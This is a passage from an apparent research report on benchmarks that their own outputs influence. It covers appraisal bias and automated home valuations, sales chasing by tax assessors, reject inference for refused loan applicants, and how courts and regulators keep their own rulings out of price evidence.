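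Calem and colleagues list five tests of the theory between 1996 and 2014. The newer appraisal data support the theory's second step. Fout and Yao found that the odds of a low appraisal fell by 4 percent for every 100 additional sales in the ZIP code that quarter. This shows that appraisers struggle where evidence is thin, but not that low appraisals then reduce sales enough to keep it thin.

The theory matters to a price checker because it concerns a benchmark that is unbiased but unreliable. If a clearinghouse had few comparable deals for volleyball players, and its uncertain estimates discouraged sponsors from signing them, it would continue to have few comparable deals. A wider acceptance range, such as the one NIL Go adopted, makes this less likely, because the range widens as uncertainty grows, whereas a lender would offer a smaller loan.

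### Old price gaps in new appraisals

Sales comparison also passes on price differences that appraisers did not cause. Suppose there are two identical homes, one worth $200,000 in a mostly white neighborhood and the other $160,000 in a mostly Black one, because lenders once avoided the second neighborhood and buyers still do. An appraiser who follows the rules compares each home with nearby sales and reports those same values. The sociologists Junia Howell and Elizabeth Korver-Glenn argue that the method carries past racial inequality into present values in this way.

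The appraiser has so far only inherited the gap, but appraisals begin to feed back into prices when someone tries to close it. If a buyer offers $200,000 for the second home, the appraisal is 20 percent below the contract price. The home would then sell for about $180,000 if Fout and Yao's average applies, though it may not for so large a difference. The next appraiser would see that lower price, and the gap would close more slowly than it would have without the appraisal check.

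Most of the large studies measure how often appraisals fall below the contract price in different neighborhoods. Grodzicki and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including work by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac researchers, that found low appraisals more often in neighborhoods with many Black residents. They object that earlier work relied on area-wide averages or on completed mortgages, which exclude sales that fell through because of low appraisals. Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, also found that low appraisals were more common in mostly minority neighborhoods, particularly for minority buyers there.

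Grodzicki and colleagues had data on individual appraisals, including those for failed sales. Without controls, low appraisals were about 65 percent more common in a neighborhood that was half Black than in one with no Black residents. Controlling for the home, the comparables, the neighborhood, the local market and the individual appraiser removed 64 percent of that gap.

To estimate how much of the remainder was caused by neighborhood composition, they used each neighborhood's Black share in the 1970 census as a stand-in for its present share, reasoning that it was too old to reflect recent market changes that might also affect appraisals. The estimated effect was a 13 percent higher chance of a low appraisal in a half-Black neighborhood. The method fails if some lasting feature of those neighborhoods, other than their residents' race, also leads to low appraisals.

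The effect largely disappeared when the appraiser had worked in the neighborhood before, or when many appraisals had taken place there in the previous quarter. Grodzicki and colleagues interpret this as a sign of poor information more than prejudice, which fits Lang and Nakamura's theory. An appraiser who lacks local evidence may still be using race as a substitute for it.

Adjustments for price growth may also contribute. FHFA's *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments* (2024) identifies racial differences in their use as an important cause of the gap. Doerner and Susin (2024) developed the argument in *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*. The Appraisal Institute, the appraisers' trade body, rejected it in *Time Adjustment Research Contains Multiple Flaws* (2024), accusing the study of misrepresenting the appraisal process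 and further demonizing the profession over racial bias. The institute has an interest in the result, but the finding does not establish intent. An appraiser with few recent sales has less evidence of local price growth.

None of these comparisons can detect an inherited gap, because the contract price already contains it. If the second home's buyer had offered $160,000, the appraiser would have confirmed the price, and the study would have recorded no problem. Grodzicki and colleagues acknowledge that measuring against the contract price removes long-run differences in value between neighborhoods.

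The studies can, however, be used to estimate roughly how much low appraisals add to those differences. In Grodzicki and colleagues' sample, 8.3 percent of appraisals were below the contract price, by an average of 4.8 percent. If half of that shortfall reaches the sale price, low appraisals reduce average prices by 0.083 × 4.8 × 0.5, or 0.2 percent, which matches Fout and Yao's estimate. In a half-Black neighborhood, neighborhood composition is estimated to make low appraisals 1.1 percentage points more common and 1.7 points deeper. The average reduction is then about 0.3 percent, so the additional loss is only 0.1 percent of the price, or around $360 on the sample's average home. Using the full unadjusted difference in how often low appraisals occur would raise the additional loss to about a quarter of 1 percent.

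Losses of this size could accumulate only if buyers and sellers took each round's recorded prices as their starting point. Even then, 20 rounds at 0.1 percent would add up to about 2 percent, so low appraisals are unlikely to have produced a 20 percent gap like the one in the example. The calculation leaves out failed sales and buyers who never made an offer because they expected a low appraisal, so it probably understates the total harm. Still, the evidence for inheritance is much stronger than the evidence that appraisal feedback is widening the gap.

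### Automated valuations

An automated valuation model (AVM) estimates a home's value from recorded sales and property data without an appraiser. It has no incentive to please a client and doesn't need the contract price, so it avoids the most obvious source of bias toward confirming that price. Calem and colleagues compared appraisals with AVM estimates for 900,000 mortgages from 2003 to 2009 and found the appraisals somewhat worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

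But an AVM depends on past sales at least as much as an appraiser does. In Calem and colleagues' later sample, contract prices averaged 3.9 percent above the AVM estimates, a gap they attribute largely to the delay before sales reach the AVM's data. Fout and Yao add that an unusual home may have few good comparables for either the appraiser or the AVM, so both can undervalue it.

Fannie Mae checks lenders' appraisals with software called Collateral Underwriter, which compares each appraisal with model estimates and data from other appraisals and flags those that look risky. When an appraiser and the software agree, they may both be relying on the same recorded sales, which would limit what Fannie Mae can learn from the software. Appraisers who want to avoid a warning could also learn to choose the comparable sales that the software rates highly, and its data would then increasingly reflect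 its own ratings.

Public estimates can influence prices directly, as the earlier evidence on Zillow's Zestimate showed. Yu, in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, reached the same conclusion from 120,482 homes sold around Philadelphia between May 2017 and May 2019, using changes in the estimates that were unrelated to the homes. People relied on the Zestimate more when private information made it harder to agree on a price. Yu suggests this reliance may reduce racial disparities because the estimate is less biased than the judgments it replaces.

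An estimate can be useful even if it influences the prices it is meant to predict. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* found that in Pittsburgh the Zestimate benefited the market overall and reduced socioeconomic inequality in housing, according to Miller, in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, a summary from Carnegie Mellon University. The study notes that the Zestimate tends to be more accurate in rich neighborhoods than in poor ones, which had raised fears that it would widen inequality. But even a rough estimate can help buyers and sellers who know little. The finding concerns how well people traded with the estimate available, and it leaves open whether the estimate became less accurate as prices followed it.

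Six US federal agencies now require quality controls on automated home valuations, under a rule set out in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). They adopted the rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and it took effect on October 1, 2025. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains that it applies to mortgage lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities when they use a computer model to value a borrower's main home for decisions on credit or securities.

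These companies must have policies and controls designed to meet five aims. According to the National Association of Realtors' *Final Rule on Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, four come from the Dodd-Frank Act: ensuring a high level of confidence in the estimates, protecting against data manipulation, avoiding conflicts of interest, and randomly testing and reviewing samples. The agencies added the fifth, complying with laws against discrimination.

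The rule's aims address feedback only indirectly. Manipulation involves tampering with data, but every recorded price in a feedback loop can be genuine. Random testing would catch an estimate that is far from sale prices but miss a wrong estimate that prices had followed. For a stricter test, a lender could record the AVM's estimate before a home goes on sale and compare it with sales in which neither party had seen an estimate or faced a low appraisal. The rule also does not cover a public website's estimate unless a lender or issuer uses it for a covered decision, although public estimates are the ones shown to move prices.

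### When assessors copy sale prices

Property-tax assessors' accuracy tests have a related problem. An assessor estimates the value of every home in an area, including those that have not sold for years, so that owners of similar homes pay similar taxes. Officials check these estimates with a ratio study, which divides the assessed value of each recently sold home by its sale price. Ratios close to 1, with little variation, suggest that assessments are accurate and fair.

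The test assumes that assessors treat sold and unsold homes alike. An assessor can break this assumption by sales chasing, which means changing a home's assessed value to match its price as soon as it sells. According to the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) definition given in MAAO (2013), a presentation for Minnesota assessors, sales chasing makes a ratio study's results invalid unless the assessor revalues similar unsold homes to the same level.

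Suppose an area has 100 identical homes, each worth $200,000 but assessed at $160,000. Ten sell, and the assessor raises those ten assessments to $200,000. The ratio study includes only the homes that sold, so every ratio is 1 and the assessments look perfect, even though the other 90 are still 20 percent too low. With a tax rate of 1 percent, the ten recent buyers pay $2,000 a year and their neighbors pay $1,600.

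In Khritankov's simulation of a housing model, accuracy scores rose because sale prices followed the model's predictions. Sales chasing raises the scores by adjusting assessments to match sale prices. It has little effect on what homes sell for, apart from any discount that buyers demand for a higher tax bill, so it is a clearer case of a corrupted accuracy test than of a feedback loop in prices.

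Sales chasing can also move assessments in only one direction. According to Jackson County's *Sales Chasing*, the Illinois county used to lower assessments to the purchase price, which cut the buyer's taxes, but did not raise them when buyers paid more than the assessed value. A ratio study would then miss homes that had been assessed too high but still show those assessed too low. The county cites a state supreme court ruling that assessors must use the same basis for everyone.

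Sales chasing is easier to detect than drift in a price check because the assessor's records include both sold and unsold homes. If assessed values rose by 25 percent for the ten homes that sold and did not change for the other 90, the assessor has chased sales. Denne (2017), in *Detecting Biased Samples in Assessment*, notes that the IAAO's standard describes five detection methods. Under the Indiana Administrative Code, local assessors and the state must consider using at least one of them, because selective reassessment makes assessments "appear more uniform than they are".

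## What has credit scoring learned about the applicants it turned down?

Property assessors' records include homes that did not sell, so an auditor can check how the assessor treated them. Lenders have no equivalent record of the people they refuse. Someone who never gets a loan can't repay it or default on it, so the lender doesn't find out whether the refusal was a mistake. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, and a few lenders have paid to collect some of the missing data.

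### Loan officers, maps and scores

Lenders once relied on loan officers' judgment, which *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Hsia, 1978) described as less precise and more subjective than scoring. During the Depression, the US government tried to make part of that judgment systematic. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, an agency that refinanced over a million troubled mortgages, mapped 239 cities between 1935 and 1940 and graded their neighborhoods from A, the safest for lenders, to D. The maps showed D areas in red, which many people think gave redlining its name. The term now means denying credit because of who lives in a neighborhood. The agency openly considered race in its grades. According to its notes on one D area in Tacoma, Washington, the area might have earned a C without its Black and immigrant residents.

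In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder used 149 of the maps and a century of census data to estimate the maps' long-run effects. They compared homes a few blocks apart on opposite sides of a border between grades. The two sides often differed before the maps existed, so they also compared these borders with other boundaries that had matching histories, and separately studied borders that seemed arbitrary, such as lines that may have been drawn only to close off a shape. Areas with the lower grade later had lower homeownership, house values and rents. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps account for 15 to 30 percent of the gap between C and D neighborhoods in homeownership and in the Black share of residents from 1950 to 1980, and 40 percent of the gap in house values.

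Other economic historians doubt that the maps caused this much. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) found that house prices were already 9 percent lower on the D side of C–D borders in 1930, at least five years before the first map, and that the D side declined further during the decade. If local real estate agents drew the lines between neighborhoods that were already diverging, comparison boundaries with similar histories could still have developed differently afterward. HOLC also drew the maps after it had made nearly all its loans. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured a third of mortgages on new homes by 1949, had its own maps. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) found that the FHA began excluding certain neighborhoods before the HOLC maps existed and changed its practice little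 afterward.

One of Aaronson and colleagues' tests avoids the objection about borders. HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, and homeownership, house values and rents later fell in cities just above that size relative to cities just below it. This is good evidence that the mapping program did harm, though only in small cities. Both sides describe discriminatory lending, and they mainly dispute how much of the damage the HOLC maps caused. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues describe a loop in which discrimination created the poor, risky neighborhoods on the maps, and the recorded risk then became a justification for more discrimination.

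Credit scoring replaced the loan officer's judgment with a formula that predicts default from an applicant's record. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under Regulation B, the rule that implements the act, a scoring system may use age as a predictive factor only if it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's text of the rule requires such a system to be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a recent period, and requires lenders to revalidate it periodically. Systems that don't use age don't have to meet these requirements.

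The rule refers to applicants, not borrowers, so the comparison should include people the lender refused. It doesn't explain how a lender could know which of them were creditworthy. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* suggests two ways to revalidate a system. A lender can calculate the delinquency rate at each score level in its loan portfolio, which covers only approved borrowers. Or it can check whether recent applicants still resemble those it used to validate the system. This check can include refused applicants, but it doesn't measure whether they would have repaid, so a lender could pass both checks while misjudging everyone it refuses.

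Regulators used to warn in their commentary that neutral scoring factors could still be challenged under the "effects test", which concerns disproportionate harm to a protected group. The version in force since July 21, 2026 omits that warning.

### Repayment nobody sees

A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves, and these selective labels can leave out most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender that approved 53,367 of them, or 14 percent. Of those loans, 8,644, or 16 percent, ended in default. LendingClub's records are consistent with a default rate among all applicants anywhere from 2 percent, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89 percent, if every one would have defaulted.

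Even the defaults a lender sees are a poor guide to the people it refused. Banasik and Crook point out in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* that a lender's records include bad payers only by accident. These borrowers looked good enough to approve, so they probably resemble good payers more than they resemble typical defaulters.

Such a lender can stay wrong. Suppose it refuses any group whose estimated default rate is above 12 percent, and after a year replaces each estimate with the default rate it has observed.

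| Applicants | First estimate | True default rate | Decision | Observed default rate | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 6% | 9% | Approve | 9% | 9% |
| Students | 8% | 14% | Approve | 14% | 14% |
| Self-employed | 15% | 8% | Refuse | None | 15% |

The lender discovers only the mistakes it made in an applicant's favor. It was too optimistic about students, and it learns this by losing money on them. It was too pessimistic about self-employed applicants, the safest of the three groups, but it can't learn this because it doesn't lend to them. From the second year it lends only to salaried applicants. It predicts that 9 percent of them will default and 9 percent do, so the model looks perfect despite its mistake about self-employed applicants.

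Real scoring models fit one formula to everybody, so they also extrapolate from approved applicants to refused ones. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that this extrapolation can be as wrong as the model's settings allow. In their example, 90 percent of applicants are of one type and 10 percent of another, and all of them would repay. The model has a single setting, which can only favor the smaller type or treat both alike. With full data it would treat them alike, and the lender would approve everyone. But if it starts by favoring the smaller type even slightly, the lender approves only that type, sees that they all repay, and retrains the model to favor them as strongly as possible. If the maximum setting is 3, the model gives the refused 90 percent about a 5 percent chance of repaying.

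Nobody in this example changes their behavior in response to the model, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes. The convergence theorem discussed earlier does not prevent this error, because the theorem assumes the lender sees everyone's outcome.

Even complete outcome data would not make a model equally accurate for everyone. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) repeatedly retrained a model on synthetic data in which 80 percent of people belonged to one group. Its accuracy settled at about 90 percent for the majority and 54 percent for the minority. A method that gives more weight to badly predicted cases narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 74 and 66 percent, but lowered overall accuracy from 84 to about 73 percent.

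### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reject inference is the attempt to work out how refused applicants would have behaved if they had been given credit. In *Can reject inference ever work?*, Hand and Henley (1993) sorted the methods into three classes: those that extend a model of approved applicants to refused ones, those that use the distribution of refused applicants' characteristics, and those that bring in supplementary information. They concluded that the distribution of refused applicants' characteristics cannot help without additional assumptions.

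LendingClub knows a good deal about its 337,277 refused applicants, including their debts and how much they asked to borrow, but those facts would be the same whether 10 or 60 percent of the applicants would have defaulted. To choose between the two figures, the lender has to assume something about how characteristics relate to repayment among people it has never lent to.

The usual assumption is that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to repay. This is reasonable if a fixed formula made every decision from the recorded data, but it fails if staff also acted on information that wasn't recorded. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an applicant whom staff refuse over a county court judgment despite a good score. Refused applicants are then riskier than their records suggest, and the lender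 can't tell by how much. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020), the correction then relies entirely on expert judgment, and nobody can test whether it is right.

A German bank received 9,780 applications, accepted 4,000 and saw 169 of those borrowers default. In 2013, researchers published a correction for the refused applicants in that data. One of them re-examined the records in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) and concluded that they do not identify what the method was correcting for. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases that a model catches, collapses. High accuracy is possible with no recall in the German data, where a model that predicted no defaults would classify about 96 percent of the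 approved borrowers correctly but catch none of the 169 who defaulted.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose accounting for the uncertainty by setting a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and training the model against the worst case within it. They prove an upper bound on the error after one update that is proportional to the average width of the ranges, counting approved applicants' ranges as zero width. Narrowing every range from 50 to 10 percentage points therefore cuts the bound by four-fifths. In simulated lending, the method performed nearly as well as a model trained on everyone's outcomes. But the ranges have to be right, and a lender with no evidence about a group can only set them at 0 to 100 percent.

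### Lending to people the model would refuse

The most direct way to learn about rejected applicants is to approve some applicants at random and see whether they repay. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this with 1,967 applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues analyzed the results. Of these borrowers, 66 percent fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of those Monedo had approved normally. Monedo usually approved 20 to 40 percent of applicants, so roughly 73 to 84 percent of the people it refused would have fallen that far behind. Most refusals were right, but about one in six to one in four turned away someone who would have paid.

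Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random sample to test reject inference methods against real outcomes. The table gives the share of loans that would be bad if the lender approved the 20 to 40 percent of applicants with the best scores.

| How the model treats refused applicants | Bad loans |
|---|---|
| Labels them all as bad | 31.4% |
| Labels them by their credit-bureau score | 25.1% |
| Labels them at assumed default rates for their score band | 24.0% |
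| Ignores them | 23.9% |
| Gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble them | 23.5% |
| Labels only a selected few (Kozodoi and colleagues' method) | 22.1% |

Most of the methods did no better, or barely better, than ignoring refused applicants. The best one labels refused applicants only when its confidence is high and they are neither very similar to approved applicants nor very different from them. It gains less than 2 percentage points.

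Missing outcomes for refused applicants did more damage when the lender tested its model than during training. In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, a test on approved applicants predicted that about 1 percent of the chosen loans would go bad, but 21 percent did. Their remedy keeps refused applicants in the test data, assigns each a random outcome weighted by an existing score, and averages over many draws. Its estimates were much closer to the truth, even when the scores were poor. Assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the balance on default, they estimate that better training is worth $2.97 a loan and better testing $29.27.

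On the same assumptions, with their average interest rate of 17 percent, a default costs about $220. The random borrowers had 27 more bad loans per hundred than normal ones, so each random loan lost about $59 more on average. The whole experiment would have cost around $117,000, though this is a rough figure because the loan terms come from US data.

A lender with a narrower question can spend less on an experiment. In the invented example, it could approve 100 self-employed applicants. If its estimate of 15 percent is right, it should expect about 15 defaults, three more than its 12 percent limit allows. If the true rate is 8 percent, it will probably see about eight. Eight or fewer defaults would occur only about 3 percent of the time if the estimate were right. The lender would risk a few extra bad loans and could open a profitable market.

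Continuous experiments can also be cheap. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulates a lender deciding how to collect from borrowers who have fallen behind. Randomizing 8 percent of the decisions for nine months lowered the performance score by about half a percent, or between $1.41 and $1.66 per decision. The study did not measure the effect on cash collected, and a poor collection decision probably costs less than a loan to someone who never repays. Employers have the same problem with applicants they don't interview, and *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares ordinary résumé screening with an algorithm that deliberately explores.

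### Learning from other decision-makers

Refused applicants often borrow elsewhere. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, checked the credit reports of refused US mortgage applicants 24 months later for missed payments on any other kind of loan. More than 90 percent of applicants in their sample had at least one loan on file, and the refused ones defaulted more often. This evidence costs far less than making bad loans, though *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that buying bureau data is unrealistic for some lenders. The evidence is also indirect, since someone who keeps up with a credit card might still have struggled with a mortgage, and it leaves out people with no other credit, whom lenders know least about.

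Monedo's poor results with credit-bureau scores do not contradict this, because those scores are themselves predictions, while Blattner and Nelson used data on borrowers' actual behavior.

Differences in leniency between loan officers provide a third kind of evidence. Suppose two officers each receive 100 similar applicants. The strict one approves 60, of whom 6 default, and the lenient one approves 70, of whom 9 default. If the lenient officer approved everyone the strict one would have, the ten extra borrowers account for the three extra defaults, so about 30 percent of applicants at the margin default.

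Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used this design at a British high-cost lender that assigned applicants to examiners almost at random. Examiners were biased against immigrant and older applicants when judged by long-run profit, the lender's preferred measure. The short-run measure the lender used to evaluate its examiners showed no bias, so even a lender that observes outcomes can draw the wrong conclusion if it measures them too early. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that the examiners' incentives caused the bias, and that a machine-learning rule aimed at long-run profit could raise profits and remove it.

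The design costs nothing extra, but it provides no evidence about applicants whom every officer refuses. It also stops working when a lender replaces its officers with a single scoring model, which treats identical applicants identically. Automation may make decisions more consistent while removing the accidental experiments that would reveal its mistakes, so deliberate random approvals become more valuable.

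### How a refusal changes the next application

Refusal also affects the applicant's credit record. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview*, scores depend on past payments, current debt, length of credit history, types of credit in use and the pursuit of new credit. Suppose two people with identical records apply for a loan, and the lender approves only one because it has money for only one. Two years later, the first has a record of 24 payments on time, while the second has a shorter history and at least one unsuccessful application. The next lender sees a real difference in their records that began with a decision unrelated to risk.

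Hiller and Jones argue in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2022) that opaque scoring makes it nearly impossible for people to escape a cycle of low ratings. This cycle also makes credit-bureau data a weaker check on a lender's refusals, because other lenders' refusals have already shaped the data.

A lender may be able to correct for the defaults that its own higher interest rates cause. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default separately at each interest rate. They think borrowers who change their finances to improve their scores are a harder problem, because the patterns the model learned then stop holding.

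### Repayment and price as evidence

Despite these complications, a lender has an advantage over a price checker because its score has limited influence on whether a borrower repays. A model that gives self-employed applicants a 15 percent chance of default does not make 15 percent of them default. If the lender approves enough of them, it can check the estimate against the share who actually default.

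A cap has much more influence over the prices the checker records, so a volleyball contract signed at the $20,000 cap is not independent evidence that the benchmark was right.

Random approval would also give the checker less information. If it approved the dealer's original $24,000 contract, it would record a price it already had. Nothing that happened afterwards would clearly show whether the dealer had paid $24,000 for six videos or $15,000 for the videos and $9,000 to help the team. Car sales would not settle the question, because they depend on much else and a sponsor may honestly overestimate what an athlete can do for its business. A large random sample could still show what parties would pay without a cap, which is useful if the benchmark is meant to measure that, but it could not show how much of the price was a gift.

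Some price decisions can be tested later. In *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a trading system on decentralized exchanges, where people trade crypto tokens without a central operator, keeps recording the market after it rejects a trade. The recordings show what happened to the price, but not exactly what the rejected trade would have earned. Home appraisals are an intermediate case, because Calem and colleagues could judge them by how well they predicted mortgage defaults. An endorsement contract has no resale market and no default, so a checker that sets its cap too low has to find the mistake from prices, many of which the parties may have chosen with the cap in mind.

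## How have courts and public bodies kept their own rulings out of the benchmark?

For more than a century, courts and public bodies have had to set fair prices in markets that their own rulings influence, in disputes over freight rates, land, office rents and medical bills. Some replaced market prices with a measure that their decisions could not move. Others kept market prices but excluded the ones they had influenced.

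### Why utility regulators gave up market value

In 1893 Nebraska passed a law that cut railroads' freight rates, and shareholders sued. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the cuts and held that a regulated company is entitled to a fair return on the fair value of its property. The Court listed evidence that could establish this value, including the original cost of construction, the present cost, the market price of the company's stocks and bonds, and its probable earnings under the rates the law prescribed.

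The stock price and the probable earnings both depend on the rates in dispute. Suppose investors want 8 percent a year from a utility that earns $1 million. They will pay $12.5 million for it, and 8 percent of $12.5 million is $1 million, so the existing rates look fair. If the regulator cuts rates until the utility earns $600,000, investors will pay $7.5 million, and the new rates look fair too. Any rate passes the test, much as any cap below $36,000 reproduced itself in the earlier model of repriced deals.

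Justice Louis Brandeis called this a "vicious circle" in a 1923 U.S. Supreme Court case about telephone rates in Missouri. Companies and regulators usually avoided it by estimating what the utility had cost, or what it would cost to build again. Rates do not affect those figures, but the estimates depended heavily on opinion. The state commission valued the Missouri company's property at $20.4 million, the company's engineers at $31.4 million, and the Court's majority at at least $25 million. Brandeis proposed using the amount that investors had prudently put into the business, which is on record and does not change with the rates the regulator sets.

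The U.S. Supreme Court did not adopt his view for two decades. According to *Fair Return on Fair Value*, the Court favored reproduction cost after the First World War, when rising prices made that measure generous to companies, and in 1930 it struck down rates that allowed a profit of 6.26 percent. In 1942 the Court ruled that the Constitution did not require regulators to use any single formula.

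The decisive case, *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), began when Cleveland and Akron complained about the price of gas from West Virginia. The Federal Power Commission valued the company's interstate property at $33.7 million, based on what it had cost, less depreciation. Hope wanted a valuation of $66 million, based on the cost of replacing it. The commission allowed a return of 6.5 percent on the lower figure, or about $2.2 million a year, which meant cutting Hope's revenue by at least $3.6 million.

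The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order. It reasoned that fair value cannot be the basis for rates because it results from them: what a business is worth depends on the rates that investors expect. From then on, courts asked whether the overall result was reasonable, meaning that the company could stay solvent, attract capital and compensate investors for their risk. The Court did not require regulators to base rates on cost, but most US regulators went on to do so.

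Cost records can fall far behind the market. In the Missouri case, witnesses estimated that labor and materials costs had risen by 45 to 50 percent since the commission's appraisals a few years earlier. Cost records can also be used to value a gas company's pipelines but not a volleyball player's name, which has no construction cost.

### Past rulings as evidence for new ones

A regulator can use cost to determine how much money investors put in, but not what return they should earn on it. Under *Hope*, that return should match what other businesses of similar risk pay, so the calculation again depends on comparables.

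The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which succeeded the Federal Power Commission, has estimated this return since the 1980s from the share prices of similar companies. In simplified form, the return equals the dividend divided by the share price, plus expected growth. A $100 share that pays $4 a year and is expected to grow by 5 percent a year implies a return of 9 percent. If FERC halved the company's profits, and this halved both the dividend and the share price, the formula would still give 9 percent as long as expected growth did not change. Earlier rulings therefore have much less influence on this estimate than they had on fair value.

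Another method, the risk-premium model, uses earlier rulings directly. It takes the gap between the returns FERC allowed in the past and the interest rates on utility bonds at the time, then adds that gap to today's bond rate. If FERC allowed 10 percent when bonds paid 6 percent, and bonds now pay 5 percent, the new return is 9 percent. If FERC should have allowed only 8 percent, the new return is 2 points too high, and that return then feeds into the next calculation. In the terms of the earlier price example, the benchmark's weight on itself is 1, so nothing corrects the error.

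FERC applied the model in a dispute over the Midcontinent power grid, where customers complained in 2013 that transmission owners' 12.38 percent return was too high. An adjustment in the model, estimated from FERC's own record, widened the gap between the allowed return and bond rates by 0.77 points for every point that bond rates fell, so the allowed return would drop by only 0.23 points. If FERC had been slow to lower returns as interest rates fell, the model would have counted that delay as evidence of what investors demanded.

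FERC rejected the model in 2019, partly because its circularity was "particularly direct and acute", then brought it back in 2020, arguing that every model is somewhat circular and that averaging several models reduces the problem. The D.C. Circuit's *MISO Transmission Owners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2022) threw out the resulting orders because FERC had not properly answered its own objections, but did not forbid circular evidence. FERC's *Order on Remand* (2024) dropped the model because the agency found nothing in the record that resolved the circularity, but left open its use in future cases. The D.C. Circuit's *MISO Transmission Owners v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2026) rejected challenges to that order from the transmission owners and Louisiana's regulator.

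Removing the model changed the allowed return from 10.02 to 9.98 percent. The change was small because the model's estimate was about 10.1 percent, close to the average of the two market-based methods. FERC's years of indecision mattered more to the parties. Lesser (2026), in *Unreasoned Decisionmaking*, attributes the changes of method to low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis, which pushed down the estimates FERC derived from share prices.

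### Land valued as if the project did not exist

When a government takes land for a road or a dam, it must usually pay the owner the land's market value, but the project may already have changed that value. Suppose a farm is worth $100,000 until the government announces a railway station nearby and local prices rise by half. If the government paid $150,000, it would be paying for value its own plans had created. If it had announced a sewage plant instead and the farm's price had fallen to $60,000, it could buy the farm for $40,000 less because of damage it had caused.

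When courts value land taken for a public project, they ask what it would be worth if the project had never been proposed. In Britain this is the no-scheme rule, or the *Pointe Gourde* principle, after a 1947 case about a quarry in Trinidad. The authorities had taken the quarry for a US naval base, and the Privy Council refused to compensate the owner for the extra stone the base would need. A related US rule measures compensation by the owner's loss. In a 1956 case about land wanted for its water power, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the taker's gain does not count.

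Valuers then have to decide when the project began to affect prices. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), which concerned land needed because of the Shasta Dam in California, the Supreme Court excluded price rises after the government committed itself to the project, if the land was probably within its scope by then. Owners of land that the government adds later get the increase. If the farm was in the station's original plan, its owner gets $100,000, but the owner of a neighboring farm that the government decided to take only after prices had risen gets $150,000.

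US federal courts also generally exclude the prices that the government paid for other parcels in the same project. An owner who expects the government to take the land is not a willing seller, so those prices are weak evidence of open-market value. This exclusion is the closest parallel to a price checker leaving out contracts that parties repriced to pass its check.

The rule is complicated to apply because valuers have to describe a market that never existed, including what owners could have built there without the project. In 2004 Lord Nicholls, a senior British judge, complained that the English law on it was complex and obscure. Parliament rewrote the law in 2017, requiring valuers to ignore any increase or decrease in land value caused by the project or the prospect of it.

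### Why one arbitrator's rent is not evidence for another

Long commercial leases in England often let the landlord reset the rent to the market level every few years. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitrator decides. Arbitrators rely on the rents of comparable buildings. If they also relied on each other's awards, one mistaken award could distort rents along a whole street.

In 1992, Mr Justice Hoffmann ruled in the High Court that an arbitrator's award for one office building was inadmissible as evidence of the rent for another. The case, reported in Estates Gazette as *Land Securities plc v Westminster City Council*, concerned Westminster City Hall in Victoria Street, London. The landlord wanted £35 per square foot and the council wanted to pay £16. The excluded award, which the landlord learned of as the hearing ended, had just valued a different office building in the same street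 at £34.

Hoffmann reasoned that a rent paid in the open market is evidence because someone was willing to pay it, whereas an award is only an arbitrator's opinion of what a hypothetical tenant would pay. The landlord replied that the arbitrator was also an expert valuer, and courts accept expert opinion. Hoffmann answered that an arbitrator must decide on the evidence the parties present, even if he privately knows that some of it is wrong. And if the arbitrator gave evidence in the second case, he could only repeat what witnesses had told him in the first. It was better to present the underlying rents directly.

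Hoffmann based the decision on the law of evidence and did not mention feedback, but the rule still prevents awards from building directly on one another. They can do so indirectly, through settlements. Hoffmann accepted that rents agreed at a review are admissible, even though landlord and tenant bargain knowing that an arbitrator will decide if they don't agree. He said only that such rents may deserve less weight. Suppose a tenant would pay £25 in the open market but settles for £30 because an arbitrator awarded £34 down the road and the tenant expects the same. The next arbitrator can't consider the £34 award but can consider the £30 settlement, even though the award raised it.

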